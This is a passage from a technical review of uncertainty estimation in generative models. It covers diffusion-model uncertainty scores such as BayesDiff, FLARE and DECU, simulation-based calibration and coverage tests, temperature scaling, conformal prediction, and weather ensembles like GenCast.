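Here ε̂ is the network's prediction, aₜ and bₜ are known constants, and ηₜ is a small amount of fresh noise. Samplers such as DDIM omit ηₜ and often take 50 large steps instead of 1,000 small ones. A flow-matching model predicts a velocity instead of noise, and its sampler usually follows that velocity from noise to data without adding more randomness.

A diffusion model resembles a VAE with a long chain of latent variables and a fixed encoder that only adds noise. The variance of ηₜ usually comes from a formula. The model still lacks a posterior over its weights. This posterior is harder to estimate than a VAE's because diffusion networks often have more than 100 million weights and must run dozens of times to produce one image.

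### Variation between seeds

Generating several images from different random seeds is easy, and it is tempting to treat their variation as the model's uncertainty. For a single step, the variance splits in the same way as the pixel variance of a VAE's decoder:

Var(xₜ₋₁ given xₜ) = Var(ηₜ) + bₜ² · (variance of ε̂ over the plausible networks)

Sampling repeatedly from one network shows only the first term, however many seeds one tries.

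Over a whole sampling run, variation between seeds can overstate or understate a model's uncertainty. If half the training photographs show cats and half show dogs, even a perfect model's outputs vary a great deal between seeds, and more data will not change that. A model that has memorised its only training photograph of a bird species produces that photograph from every seed when asked to generate that species, although it has learned almost nothing about it.

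Video models make confident errors of this sort. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, asked one for a video of "Jeff Einstein" walking on a beach and got Albert Einstein. Their own method, S-QUBED, nevertheless uses variation between seeds and calls it epistemic. A language model expands a prompt such as "a cat doing something" into ten detailed prompts, and the video model makes ten videos from each. Other networks turn the prompts and videos into vectors, from which the method estimates two entropies:

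total uncertainty = h(V|Z) + h(Z|ℓ)

The first term, which Mei and colleagues label epistemic, is the spread of the videos V for a fixed detailed prompt Z. The second, which they label aleatoric, is the spread of the detailed prompts that fit the original prompt ℓ.

Mei and colleagues label h(V|Z), the entropy of the video given a detailed prompt, as epistemic. They argue, plausibly, that a model trained only on cats and dogs would respond to a request for a roaring lion with a scatter of different wrong videos. But if all ten videos showed Albert Einstein instead, h(V|Z) would be low. Even a perfect model would vary the lighting and camera angle, so h(V|Z) need not shrink with more data. The calculation also doesn't use a posterior over the model's weights. To get total uncertainty, the method adds the vagueness of the original prompt to h(V|Z), but this sum is exact only if the detailed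 prompt can be identified from the video. If the model ignores its prompt, the formula still adds the prompt's vagueness. The method also needs 100 videos per prompt, and Mei and colleagues could not test it on Google's Veo 3, which allowed them between 5 and 20 videos a month.

### BayesDiff

Kou, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *BayesDiff*, start from a trained network and fit a Laplace approximation to the weights of its last layer, keeping only the diagonal. This gives a variance for each pixel of the predicted noise. The method then carries a variance for every pixel of the image through the sampling steps, starting from zero:

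Var(xₜ₋₁) = aₜ² Var(xₜ) − 2aₜbₜ Cov(xₜ, ε̂) + bₜ² Var(ε̂) + Var(ηₜ)

The covariance appears because the predicted noise depends on the current image. To estimate it, the algorithm draws about ten versions of xₜ from a Gaussian with the current mean and variance and runs the network on each. With 50 sampling steps, this adds about 500 network runs. A faster version calculates the uncertainty at only some steps and at most doubles the sampling time. The image's uncertainty score is the sum of its final pixel variances.

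Kou and colleagues generated 60,000 images with each of several models and kept the 50,000 with the lowest uncertainty scores. This lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of U-ViT, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, from 7.24 to 6.81 at a resolution of 256 × 256, and that of another model, ADM, from 8.68 to 8.48. High-scoring images tended to have cluttered backgrounds, and low-scoring ones plain backgrounds. On CelebA, nearly all the generated faces were good, so diversity affected FID more than quality did, and FID followed a different trend across groups of images sorted by uncertainty.

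The calculation treats the weights as if the sampler drew new ones at every step, but a plausible alternative network would use the same weights throughout. If a different set of weights shifts a pixel by about 0.01 at each of 50 steps, the standard deviation of the total shift is 0.07 when the shifts are independent and 0.5 when they all go in the same direction. The covariance term does not correct for this, because it comes from running the one trained network on different inputs.

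### Generative uncertainty

Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, use the same last-layer Laplace approximation but keep each sampled set of weights for a whole image:

1. Generate an image from some starting noise with the trained network.
2. Draw five sets of last-layer weights, and generate an image with each from the same starting noise.
3. Pass the images through CLIP, a pretrained network that turns pictures into vectors reflecting their content.
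4. Fit a Gaussian to these vectors and take its entropy as the score.

If vₖ is the variance of feature k across the images, the entropy is

u = ½ Σₖ log[2πe(vₖ + σ²)]

where σ is a small constant, such as 0.001. With 50 sampling steps, the five additional images take 250 network runs on top of the original 50. Using one additional image and 25 steps reduces this to 25 runs.

Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 ImageNet images with each model and kept 10,000. The table also shows precision, the share of generated images that lie among the real ones in a feature space, and recall, the share of real images that lie among the generated ones. The realism and rarity scores measure where an image lies relative to a reference set of real images and involve no uncertainty.

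| Images kept | FID, ADM | FID, U-ViT | Precision, U-ViT | Recall, U-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.31 | 9.46 | 60.9% | 73.8% |
| Lowest BayesDiff score | 11.20 | 9.16 | 61.8% | 73.7% |
| Lowest generative uncertainty | 10.14 | 7.89 | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Best rarity score | 10.09 | 8.37 | 67.2% | 67.8% |
| Best realism score | 9.76 | 8.24 | 70.3% | 69.1% |

The lower-compute version with 25 extra runs reached an FID of 10.36 on ADM, still much better than BayesDiff. The gain is large given that the two methods share a posterior, and most of it seems to come from the feature space. When Jazbec and colleagues computed their score from pixels instead, it became as sensitive to the background as BayesDiff's.

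Morales, Jurie and Fadili (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning*, discuss a method for medical images by Ekmekci and Cetin, which compares an ensemble's images pixel by pixel. They point out that this works if the same organ always appears at about the same size and position. Otherwise, the pixels differ whenever an object's position changes from one image to another.

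The feature space has drawbacks too. CLIP's features are suited to natural images, so the method does not carry over directly to molecules or text. Some ImageNet classes also score higher than others, so filtering changes the mix of classes, which helps explain the lower recall. The realism score did better on precision, as expected, since it measures closeness to real images. But the two scores were only weakly correlated (−0.27), and combining them gave an FID of 7.60 on U-ViT, better than either alone.

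### FLARE and the case against last-layer methods

Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, object to BayesDiff on two grounds. Its formula includes the sampling noise ηₜ, which is aleatoric, and its posterior covers only the last layer. Their alternative, FLARE (Fisher–Laplace Randomized Estimator), drops the noise and uses weights from the whole network. It picks m weights at random, builds the curvature matrix H of the training loss for those weights, and computes

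Σ = (H + λI)⁻¹

where λ is a small damping constant. It then generates a sample with the trained network and updates a covariance matrix C at each step:

Cₜ₋₁ = aₜ²Cₜ + bₜ² JₜΣJₜᵀ

Jₜ contains the derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to the chosen weights. The score is the total variance of the finished sample, computed as the sum of the diagonal of C₀.

FLARE generates no additional samples, but it needs derivatives at every step. One way to compute the score is to solve a linear system for each output at each step, which means 48,000 systems for a time series of 80 values and 600 steps. A low-rank approximation of Σ with r directions instead needs r passes through the network per step.

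The recursion also leaves out the covariance between the current sample and the next prediction. To justify this theoretically, Gupta and colleagues show only that the omitted term shrinks at the same rate as the terms they keep. Their measurements are more persuasive, since including the covariance changed the score by an average of 0.003% on one data set and 0.005% on another, over 80 sampling runs for each. This is surprisingly little, given that the same weights act on nearly the same input at neighbouring steps, and it may not hold for larger networks.

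#### The experiments

The simplest test uses nine tight clusters of points on a 3 × 3 grid. A diffusion model trained on them sometimes generates points in the empty space between clusters. BayesDiff and a last-layer version of FLARE gave many of these points low uncertainty scores, while FLARE gave them high ones. The last layer has only 66 of the network's 7,810 weights. It combines features computed by the earlier layers, so if a point between two clusters produces nearly the same features as a real point, its last-layer variance will be low.

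For time series, Gupta and colleagues kept the samples with the lowest scores (half of them, or a quarter for "chirps", which are waves of rising frequency) and trained a classifier to tell them from real data. The table shows the percentage by which this filtering reduced the classifier's advantage over guessing. For example, a fall in accuracy from 70% to 55% would be a 75% reduction.

| Data | BayesDiff | FLARE, last layer only | FLARE, random weights |
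|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | 13% | 47% | 93% |
| Chirps | 42% | 59% | 74% |
| Damped waves | 10% | −19% | 85% |

The paper's text gives the last figure as 76%, which would not change the ranking. On the chirps, FLARE used 4,412 random weights, fewer than the 10,320 in the last layer, so its advantage does not come from using more weights.

The results only partly support the two objections. Removing the sampling noise cannot be the whole explanation, because BayesDiff also failed on the grid with the DDIM sampler, which adds no noise. Kou and colleagues' ImageNet filtering results also came from samplers without added noise. The last-layer version of FLARE did better than BayesDiff on two of the three kinds of time series, although Gupta and colleagues say last-layer methods often underperform.

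#### The theorem

Gupta and colleagues also prove that the error from using m random weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. They note that the last layer has no comparable guarantee, but this does not show that last-layer methods fail. The theorem does not apply to their own experiments because it requires m to be at least the number of training examples times the number of outputs per example. The chirp data have 8,000 sequences of 80 values, so m would have to be at least 640,000, but the whole network has only 72,496 weights.

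A more serious problem is that the proof sets λ to zero and replaces the inverse with a pseudoinverse, which assigns zero variance to any direction in weight space that the training data leave completely undetermined. With the λ of 10⁻⁶ used in the experiments, the variance in such a direction is a million. The theorem therefore leaves out the directions where uncertainty should be greatest.

For a given λ, using a subset of the weights and holding the rest fixed can only lower the variance, whether the subset is random or the last layer. FLARE therefore underestimates the full Laplace variance too, although it may rank samples better.

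The last layer of a very large network was enough to produce the gains in ranking ImageNet images that Jazbec and colleagues reported. But there is no reason to expect the last layer to be enough for estimating the total variance that comes from the weights, and the grid shows how it can fail. Gupta and colleagues tested only synthetic data and small networks, so it is still unknown whether random weights would also rank images better.

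### Molecules, and whether the posterior matters

*Uncertainty Estimation for Molecular Diffusion Models* (Seij, Naesseth and colleagues, 2026) applies a last-layer Laplace approximation to two 3D molecule generators, EDM and GeoLDM. The trained model runs as usual, but during the last 100 of 1,000 steps the method also predicts the noise with several sampled sets of weights. It then averages the variance of these predictions over steps, atoms and features.

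Each model generated 10,000 molecules after training on QM9, a collection of small organic molecules. The score's rank correlations with three measures of quality were negative, as they should be, and roughly twice as strong as those for the model's own negative log-likelihood.

| Quality measure | EDM, uncertainty | EDM, likelihood | GeoLDM, uncertainty | GeoLDM, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
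| Stable molecule | −0.284 | −0.150 | −0.333 | −0.171 |
| Stable atoms | −0.305 | −0.160 | −0.334 | −0.178 |
| Chemically valid | −0.212 | −0.100 | −0.266 | −0.147 |

Generating 20,000 molecules with EDM and keeping the 10,000 with the lowest scores raised the share of stable molecules by about 10%, roughly as much as switching to GeoLDM, a better model. The share of unique molecules fell by about 1%. On GEOM-Drugs, a collection of larger, drug-like molecules, selecting by uncertainty or by likelihood was not meaningfully better than selecting at random.

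The most informative result comes from an ablation in which Seij and colleagues replaced the Laplace approximation with the same amount of random noise on every last-layer weight. This noise does not depend on how well the training data determine each weight. The correlations for EDM were −0.269, −0.291 and −0.216, almost the same as with the Laplace approximation. The researchers concluded that the score is closer to a measure of sensitivity than of epistemic uncertainty.

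The prior may explain this. The Laplace variance of a weight is 1/(h + λ), where h is the curvature from the data and λ comes from the prior. With the default λ of 1, any weight with a curvature far below 1 gets a variance close to 1 regardless of the data. A different λ might separate the two methods. As it stands, the experiment shows that a score can identify bad molecules without measuring how much the model has learned.

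### What filtering can show

Most of these scores have passed the same kind of test, which checks whether discarding the highest-scoring samples improves the rest. The result depends only on how the scores rank the samples. Multiplying every BayesDiff variance by 1,000 would leave the same 50,000 images and the same FID, but the stated standard deviations would be about 32 times larger. Rank correlations also ignore the size of the scores. Mei and colleagues call their uncertainty estimates calibrated because the estimates have a negative rank correlation with accuracy, measured by how closely a generated video resembles a reference video. Calibration usually concerns the values themselves.

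An uncertainty score can also rank samples well for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge. For example, cluttered images are harder to generate, and more of their pixels change when the model's weights change. The reason for a good ranking doesn't matter when discarding bad images, but it matters when judging whether more training data would help or estimating how far a generated molecule's atoms are likely to be from a realistic arrangement.

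Checking the size of the uncertainty requires a correct answer for each sample, which an image generated from pure noise doesn't have. Coverage tests are possible in tasks such as deblurring, where the original photograph is available.

### Does the uncertainty fall with more data?

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training set grows, which can be tested without knowing the correct answer for any sample. Berry, Brando and Meger (2024), in *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks*, tested this with DECU, an ensemble of five image generators. Training five complete models would take too much computation, so they froze nearly all of the 456 million weights in a pretrained diffusion model. Each ensemble member learns only its own version of the 512,000-weight layer that turns a class label into a vector. This cut training time by 87%, but each member still took seven days on one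 graphics card.

To generate an image, one member handles the early steps, and at a chosen branching point all five continue separately from the same state. If μᵢ is the next state that member i predicts, the uncertainty is

I = −(1/5) Σᵢ log[ (1/5) Σⱼ exp(−‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²) ]

The score is 0 if all five agree and approaches log 5, or 1.61, as they move apart. It is 0.70 if every pair is at a squared distance of 1, and already 1.58 at a squared distance of 5. Since each state contains 12,288 numbers, a squared distance of 5 means an average difference of only about 0.02 per number. Berry and colleagues therefore measure the score immediately after branching. Branching just before the last of 200 steps requires only four extra network runs per image.

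They interpret the formula as the mutual information between the output and the weights. However, for a sampler without added noise, the exact mutual information would be log 5 whenever the five outputs differ at all. The score is better understood as a distance mapped to a fixed range, so its value depends on the scale of the states.

For the test, they divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into four groups. Each ensemble member saw 1 random image per class in the first group of 100 classes, 10 in the second, 100 in the third, and all 1,300 or so in the remaining 700 classes. On average, the uncertainty was lower for classes with more images. When the members worked separately from the start, the similarity between their images, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.36, 0.37, 0.41 and 0.51 for classes with 1, 10, 100 and about 1,300 images. The spread within each group was about 0.1, so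 the score is not very informative about any single class.

The design makes this result less clear-cut. When each of the five members had only one image of a class, they generally trained on different photographs, but for the largest classes they all trained on the same ones, so some of the disagreement reflects differences between photographs. The frozen weights also came from a model trained on ImageNet, which had probably already learned what the rare classes look like. In that case, the ensemble measures only uncertainty about which vector belongs to which label. It gives no score for an unconditional generator and was not designed to compare individual images of one class.

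#### Uncertainty about the whole distribution

Morales and colleagues argue that scores for single samples don't capture uncertainty about how closely the learned distribution matches the real one. They define this uncertainty as the variance in a measure of the distance between the two distributions across training runs with different random starting weights. They propose measuring this distance with a precision–recall curve, which shows how much of the generated data is realistic at each level of coverage of the real data.

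In a proof of concept, they trained 30 diffusion models for each setting on two-dimensional points arranged in eight clusters around a ring, and plotted the band containing the middle 80% of the curves. The band was narrowest for networks of intermediate depth, with two or four blocks, and wider for those with one or eight. In a second experiment, they trained the four-block network on between 2,500 and 10,000 points. With less data, the bands widened and the average curves got worse.

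The band shows how much a model's quality depends on randomness in training, but a narrow band does not mean that the models are right. If all 30 models missed the same cluster, their curves would agree closely. Even if each model missed a different cluster, the curves could be nearly identical while the models disagreed about where the data lie. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that 30 training runs may be impractical for large models, and that for images the result would depend on the feature space used to compare them.

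## Testing and correcting the stated uncertainty

Checking whether a stated uncertainty is the right size requires cases where the true value is known. Simulation provides such cases for latent variables, because an experimenter who draws z from the prior and generates x from that z knows which z produced x.

### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, built a general test on this idea. For a VAE it runs as follows:

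1. Draw a latent point z\* from the prior.
2. Decode z\* and draw an image x, including the decoder's noise.
3. Encode x and draw L samples from q(z|x).
4. For each latent coordinate, count the samples that lie below the true value. This count, the rank, is between 0 and L.
5. Repeat for many latent points and plot a histogram of the ranks for each coordinate.

If q(z|x) equals the exact posterior, the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. The first two steps draw z\* and x together, so given x, z\* is a draw from p(z|x). The true value and the L samples are then L + 1 draws from one distribution, and the true value is equally likely to take any of the L + 1 places when they are sorted. A single simulated image is weak evidence, because even an exact 90% interval misses the true value in one case out of ten, and a far too wide interval never misses it.

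With 2,000 images, 99 samples per image and 20 bins, each bin should hold about 100 images if the posterior is calibrated, and 99% of bins should hold between roughly 75 and 125. If the encoder finds the right mean but only half the right standard deviation, the true value lands too often at the extremes, so the two outermost bins hold about 411 images each and the middle ones about 50. This ∪ shape indicates that the posterior is too narrow. A posterior that is too wide produces a ∩ shape, and one whose samples are systematically too low produces a histogram that rises towards high ranks.

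Each histogram covers only one coordinate. If two latent variables have a correlation of 0.9 in the exact posterior, and the encoder gives both the correct variance but no correlation, both histograms are flat although the joint distribution is badly wrong. A variant called TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points) catches such errors by ranking each sample's distance from a random reference point. Flat ordinary rank histograms do not guarantee a perfect posterior even with unlimited simulations, but flat TARP histograms do, according to Delaunoy's doctoral thesis, *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2024).

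### Expected coverage

The same simulated cases also give the expected coverage, which is the coverage averaged over draws from the prior. Suppose an encoder gives a 90% interval for one latent coordinate of each of 1,000 simulated images. The standard error of the share of intervals that contain the true value is √(0.9 × 0.1/1000), or 0.95 percentage points, so a calibrated encoder should have coverage between about 88% and 92%. Coverage of 78% would show that the encoder is overconfident. If the posteriors are Gaussian with the right means, its intervals would be about three quarters as wide as they should be.

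To test several coordinates at once, researchers usually use the highest-density region, which is the smallest region with the stated probability. *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (2022) shows that testing this region's coverage is a special case of the rank test, with points ranked by the density the approximate posterior assigns them. However, the region depends on the choice of coordinates. In Delaunoy's example, the 95% region for a standard Gaussian variable runs from −1.95 to 1.95. Exponentiating those endpoints gives 0.14 to 7.02, but the smallest 95% region for the exponentiated variable runs from 0.03 to 5.23. A posterior can therefore pass in one set of coordinates and fail in another, which is awkward for latent variables, whose scale is often arbitrary. Ranks along a single axis avoid this problem because stretching the axis does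 not change them.

Coverage can also look right when the posterior's shape is wrong. *Generative Modeling* (2025), a review, trained networks on 8,000 simulated Ebola epidemics to infer the parameters behind an epidemic curve, and tested them on another 2,000. Coverage was close to nominal, but the ranks were not uniform for three of the parameters.

A completely collapsed latent coordinate, for which the encoder always returns the prior, passes both tests. Testers therefore also report the average log-density that the approximate posterior gives to the true value, which rewards precision. The two criteria can favor different networks. Delaunoy trained several networks to infer the gravity and drag acting on a falling feather and ran the rank test on 1,000 simulated falls. A network that outputs the posterior directly failed (p = 0.00003), while one that estimates a likelihood ratio did not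 (p = 0.22). But the first had a higher average log-density, 1.55 against 0.90, so on average it was closer to the exact posterior.

### Results with known simulators

Most evidence from these tests comes from simulation-based inference, in which a scientist has a simulator of, say, an epidemic or a black-hole collision and wants to infer the parameters that produced an observation. A network trained on simulated pairs of parameters and observations corresponds to a VAE's encoder. The simulator corresponds to the decoder, but it is fixed in advance and the scientist trusts it.

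Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured expected coverage for the main methods of the time on seven problems, with between 1,024 and 131,072 training simulations. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but it could still occur with many. Hermans and colleagues argue that credible regions that are too small do more harm in science than regions that are too large, because small ones can lead researchers to reject a true theory.

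Limited training data and imperfect training are the more likely causes of this result. The variance shrinkage of factorised encoders does not explain it, because that shrinkage comes from the ELBO. Networks that output a posterior directly train on the log-density of the true parameters instead, which penalises posteriors that exclude those parameters. With unlimited data, this objective tends to make a posterior too wide if its shape is too simple.

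Sequential methods were much harder to test because they concentrate their simulations around a single observation. Each new observation needs a new round of simulation and training, and Hermans and colleagues repeated this for 300 observations per setting. This took about 2,800 processor-days per method, compared with 200 for networks that handle any observation. They could test those networks on at least 5,000 cases.

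#### Repairs

Hermans and colleagues found that averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage, although the average could still be overconfident. Training each network on a random resample of the data did not always help, perhaps because each resample contained fewer distinct simulations.

Delaunoy describes a repair called balancing for networks that estimate likelihood ratios. Such a network is a classifier d that distinguishes true pairs of parameters and observations from randomly shuffled ones. Balancing adds a penalty to the training objective unless

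(average of d over true pairs) + (average of d over shuffled pairs) = 1

A perfect classifier and one that always answers 0.5 both satisfy this condition, but one that averages 0.9 on true pairs and 0.3 on shuffled pairs does not. Delaunoy proves that a balanced classifier is, in a specific average sense, less confident than the perfect one. The theorem does not guarantee coverage, but in experiments balanced methods were mostly either close to calibrated or too cautious.

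Another fix is to put a distribution over the network's weights, as Bayesian decoders do. Delaunoy chose the prior over weights so that, before training, the average output of the sampled networks equals the prior over the simulator's parameters, which has correct coverage. Averaging 100 sampled networks then gave posteriors that were cautious, or only slightly overconfident, with as few as about ten simulations. However, the method sometimes needed several orders of magnitude more simulations than an ordinary network to reach the same precision.

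#### Recent tests

In Hough and Bloom (2026), *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries*, a network infers 16 properties of pairs of stars that pass in front of each other. Over 4,999 held-out simulations, all 16 rank histograms were approximately flat. Coverage was mostly within one or two percentage points of the stated level, but it was one to three points too low for an angle that describes the orbit's orientation. This angle has almost no effect on the data when the orbit is nearly circular. With so many simulations, chance explains deviations of about 1.4 points for 50% intervals but only 0.6 for 95% intervals, so some of the small errors are probably real.

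Other 2026 results are more mixed. *OneFlowSBI* (Nautival, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested a flow-matching model on ten standard problems with 1,000 cases each. Its posteriors were close to nominal on eight, slightly overconfident on one and clearly overconfident on another whose observations contain many irrelevant numbers. *GenSBI* (2026) reports TARP curves on the diagonal for five standard problems, after a million training simulations each. *High-Dimensional Simulation-Based Inference in Latent Spaces* (2026) samples in a learned latent space and decodes the results. In two settings this was 42 and 19 times faster than sampling the quantities of interest directly, but 90% intervals covered only 87% and 82% of the true values.

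Neural posteriors can therefore be calibrated to within a percentage point or two when the simulator is known, simulations are plentiful and the observations are not too difficult. A VAE's encoder meets the first condition only weakly, because its simulator is the decoder, which is an estimate.

### Why a VAE can pass and still be wrong

*GILBO* (2018) ran the rank test on three generative adversarial networks trained on CelebA, whose generators turn a 64-dimensional z into a face. For each network, it trained an encoder on generated faces with known z. All three rank histograms were ∩-shaped, so the encoders' distributions over z were too wide. One would expect this from an objective that rewards density at the true z. An encoder trained with the ELBO would more likely produce a ∪-shaped histogram.

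The rank test detects errors in the encoder relative to its own decoder, but it cannot detect errors in the decoder. In the linear model, for example, a noise variance of 0.04 instead of the true 0.25 cut the coverage of 95% intervals to 57%. The test would still give that model a flat histogram, because the same wrong variance generates the simulated data. The failure would go unnoticed on real images, where the true z is unknown. Even the idea of a true z is doubtful when the model could rotate its latent axes without changing p(x).

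The simulated images can also differ from the real ones used to train the encoder. Some draws from the prior fall in latent regions where no training image lies, and the decoder may turn them into images unlike any digit. Errors on these images worsen the test result even if the encoder handles real digits well.

One check that uses real images is to average q(z|x) over many of them and compare the result with the prior. The two match if the model matches the data and the encoder is exact. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the encoder or the decoder, and a fully collapsed model passes the check.

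Scientific simulators have the same problem in milder form. *Amortized Posteriors for Estimation of Material Constitutive Parameters from Multimodal Measurements* (2026), which infers the properties of metals from small punch tests, warns that its calibration checks do not validate the simulator against the experiment. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) tested posteriors on data with known parameters from outside the simulator, and those trained only on simulations failed the rank test. In a wind-tunnel problem, no method produced uniform ranks, even after correction with 1,000 such cases.

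### Temperature correction

If a model's stated uncertainty is wrong by a roughly constant factor, a single number fitted on held-out data can correct it. For a classifier, this number is the temperature T, which divides the scores that the network converts into probabilities. In a yes-or-no problem, a score difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88, and T = 2 reduces that probability to 0.73. Dividing by T does not change the order of the answers, so accuracy stays the same.

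For a Gaussian, raising the density to the power 1/T and rescaling it so that it integrates to 1 multiplies the variance by T. The value that maximises the likelihood of the held-out data is

T = average of (error² / stated variance)

Jordahn and colleagues made this kind of correction by multiplying the variances of their jointly trained networks by a fitted constant. For a VAE's decoder, the constant can be fitted to errors on held-out images. The encoder's errors can be measured only on simulated pairs of z and x, so any mistake in the decoder carries over to the corrected posterior.

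A single constant T cannot repair errors that vary between inputs. Suppose half the inputs have errors of the stated size and the other half have errors three times as large. The best T is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Before correction, the 95% intervals cover 95% of the first half and 49% of the second. After correction, they cover nearly 100% and 86%. The average log-likelihood improves, but the intervals for the first half are now more than twice as wide as they should be, and those for the second half are still too narrow.

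### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the assumption of a constant error factor with a ranking argument much like the one behind simulation-based calibration. To obtain 90% regions from any model, one proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a score that is high when an outcome fits the model's prediction badly.
2. Compute the score for n held-out cases with known outcomes.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position ⌈0.9(n + 1)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
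4. For a new input, include in the region every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 held-out cases, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If a new case comes from the same distribution as the held-out cases, its score is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality, provided the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with independent draws from one distribution.

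*Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (2023) applies the method to approximate posteriors, with 1/q(z|x) as the score. The region contains all points whose density exceeds a threshold, and it shrinks if the original posterior was too wide or grows if it was too narrow. For a VAE, the held-out pairs would again have to come from the decoder, so the guarantee would hold only for images that the decoder generates.

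#### Regions built from generated samples

Conformal prediction is better suited to conditional generators, because their outputs can be compared with real outcomes. In photo restoration, for example, a researcher can generate 20 restorations of each damaged picture in a held-out set. The score is the distance from the true original to the nearest restoration, and the held-out scores determine a threshold. For a new picture, the region contains every image within that threshold of at least one of its 20 restorations. If the generator is poor, the threshold is large and the region is nearly useless, but the coverage is still correct.

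Generators can therefore be compared by the size of their regions but not by their coverage. *Conformal Reliability* (2026) built regions for the same synthetic data, once with a VAE and once with a diffusion model. Both reached the target coverage, but the VAE's regions were consistently smaller. In some tasks, such as question answering, the correct output may not be among the samples. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) adds an "everything else" element to the set when necessary. This preserves the guarantee, but a set with that element gives the user little information.

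#### Average coverage and individual cases

The guarantee applies to average coverage over many cases. Suppose that 95% of the held-out photographs are sharp and 5% are blurred, and that the regions contain the truth for 92% of the sharp ones and 50% of the blurred ones. Overall coverage is then about 90%, as guaranteed. However, the region for a blurred photograph has only a 50% chance of containing the truth, and the guarantee does not distinguish blurred photographs from sharp ones. If half of all photographs are blurred the following year, overall coverage falls to 71%. This does not violate the guarantee mathematically, because the new photographs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

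Uneven coverage across inputs is hard to avoid. Delaunoy cites a 2012 result by Vladimir Vovk that no method can guarantee coverage for each input in a rich input space without assumptions about the distribution. *Generative Score Inference for Multimodal Data* (2026) obtains a guarantee for each input, but its error bound includes the generator's error, which users do not know. *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction* (2026) draws more of a fixed number of samples for difficult inputs. This made the regions smaller and the coverage more even, though still not equal.

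### Weather forecasts

Unlike a VAE's latent variables, a weather forecast can be checked against the true outcome within days. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained *GenCast*, a diffusion model, on global weather records from 1979 to 2018. Given the last two states of the atmosphere, the model generates the state 12 hours later, and repeating this 30 times gives a 15-day forecast. Different random noise and slightly different starting conditions produce an ensemble of 50 forecasts.

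Forecasters compare the ensemble's spread with its error. For an ensemble of M forecasts,

spread/skill ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × (standard deviation of the ensemble) / (root mean squared error of its mean)

The square root corrects for the random error in an average of only M forecasts. With five members the factor is 1.10, so without it a perfect ensemble would score 0.91. A ratio below 1 means overconfidence. Forecasters also use rank histograms, and Talts and colleagues took their way of interpreting histogram shapes from this practice. In the forecasters' version, the ensemble members replace the posterior samples and the observed weather replaces the true z. Because the weather does not come from the model, these histograms can reveal errors in the generator itself.

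In tests on 2019 weather, GenCast's ratio was usually close to 1 and its histograms tended to be flat. Its calibration was as good as or better than that of ENS, the leading physics-based ensemble, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. At short lead times the test favours ensembles that are too narrow, because it treats a single reconstruction of the weather as the truth. An ensemble that represents real uncertainty about the starting conditions therefore scores worse.

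GenCast was also more accurate than ENS, as measured by the CRPS, on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, so its good calibration did not come from vague forecasts. The spread also varied sensibly in individual cases. Seven days before Typhoon Hagibis struck Japan in October 2019, the forecast tracks covered a wide range of scenarios, and they converged as landfall approached.

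Neither using a generative model nor perturbing a deterministic one guarantees a calibrated ensemble. Price and colleagues built a second ensemble from GraphCast, a neural network that makes one forecast for each starting state, by perturbing those states. The ensemble was consistently overconfident, with spread-skill ratios below 1 and ∪-shaped rank histograms, even after they added perturbations to increase its spread. *Kilometer-Scale Convection Allowing Model Emulation using Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) describes StormCast, a regional diffusion model whose five-member ensembles were also too narrow. The paper suggests adding uncertainty about the starting conditions, which GenCast's ensembles include.

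These scores are still averages over places and days, so overconfident forecasts of storms and overcautious forecasts of calm weather could cancel out. One test year also contains few examples of any particular type of extreme event. Weather services can break the scores down by region, season or type of event as outcomes accumulate, but there may never be enough cases of the rarest events to measure coverage.

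## Distances and paths in latent space

Some methods use uncertainty estimates to calculate how far apart two latent points are. These distances matter because people read latent spaces as maps. A biologist may encode proteins as points on a plane, treat neighbouring points as related proteins, and look for plausible intermediates between them. This works only if the distances are meaningful, and in an ordinary VAE they are largely arbitrary.

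### Latent coordinates are not unique

Training fits p(x), and many latent spaces give the same p(x). In 2018, Hauberg showed this with a transformation that rotates each latent point z about the origin by an angle of sin(π‖z‖) radians. The angle depends only on the distance from the origin, so each ring of points around the origin turns as a whole. A standard Gaussian has the same density everywhere on such a ring, so the rotation leaves the prior unchanged. If the decoder first undoes the rotation, every image has the same probability as before.

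The transformation changes the distances between points. Suppose A lies 0.5 from the origin and B and C lie 1.5 from it, with B in the same direction as A and C 115° away from that direction. A is then 1.0 from B and 1.8 from C. The transformation turns A by 57° towards C, and turns B and C by 57° the other way. A is now 1.8 from B and 1.0 from C, so its nearest neighbour has changed even though the model describes the data exactly as well as before.

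The ELBO may be slightly higher for one of the two spaces, because the transformation turns a factorised Gaussian q(z|x) into a distribution that the encoder cannot output. This difference comes from the encoder's limits, so it is no reason to trust the distances in the space with the higher ELBO.

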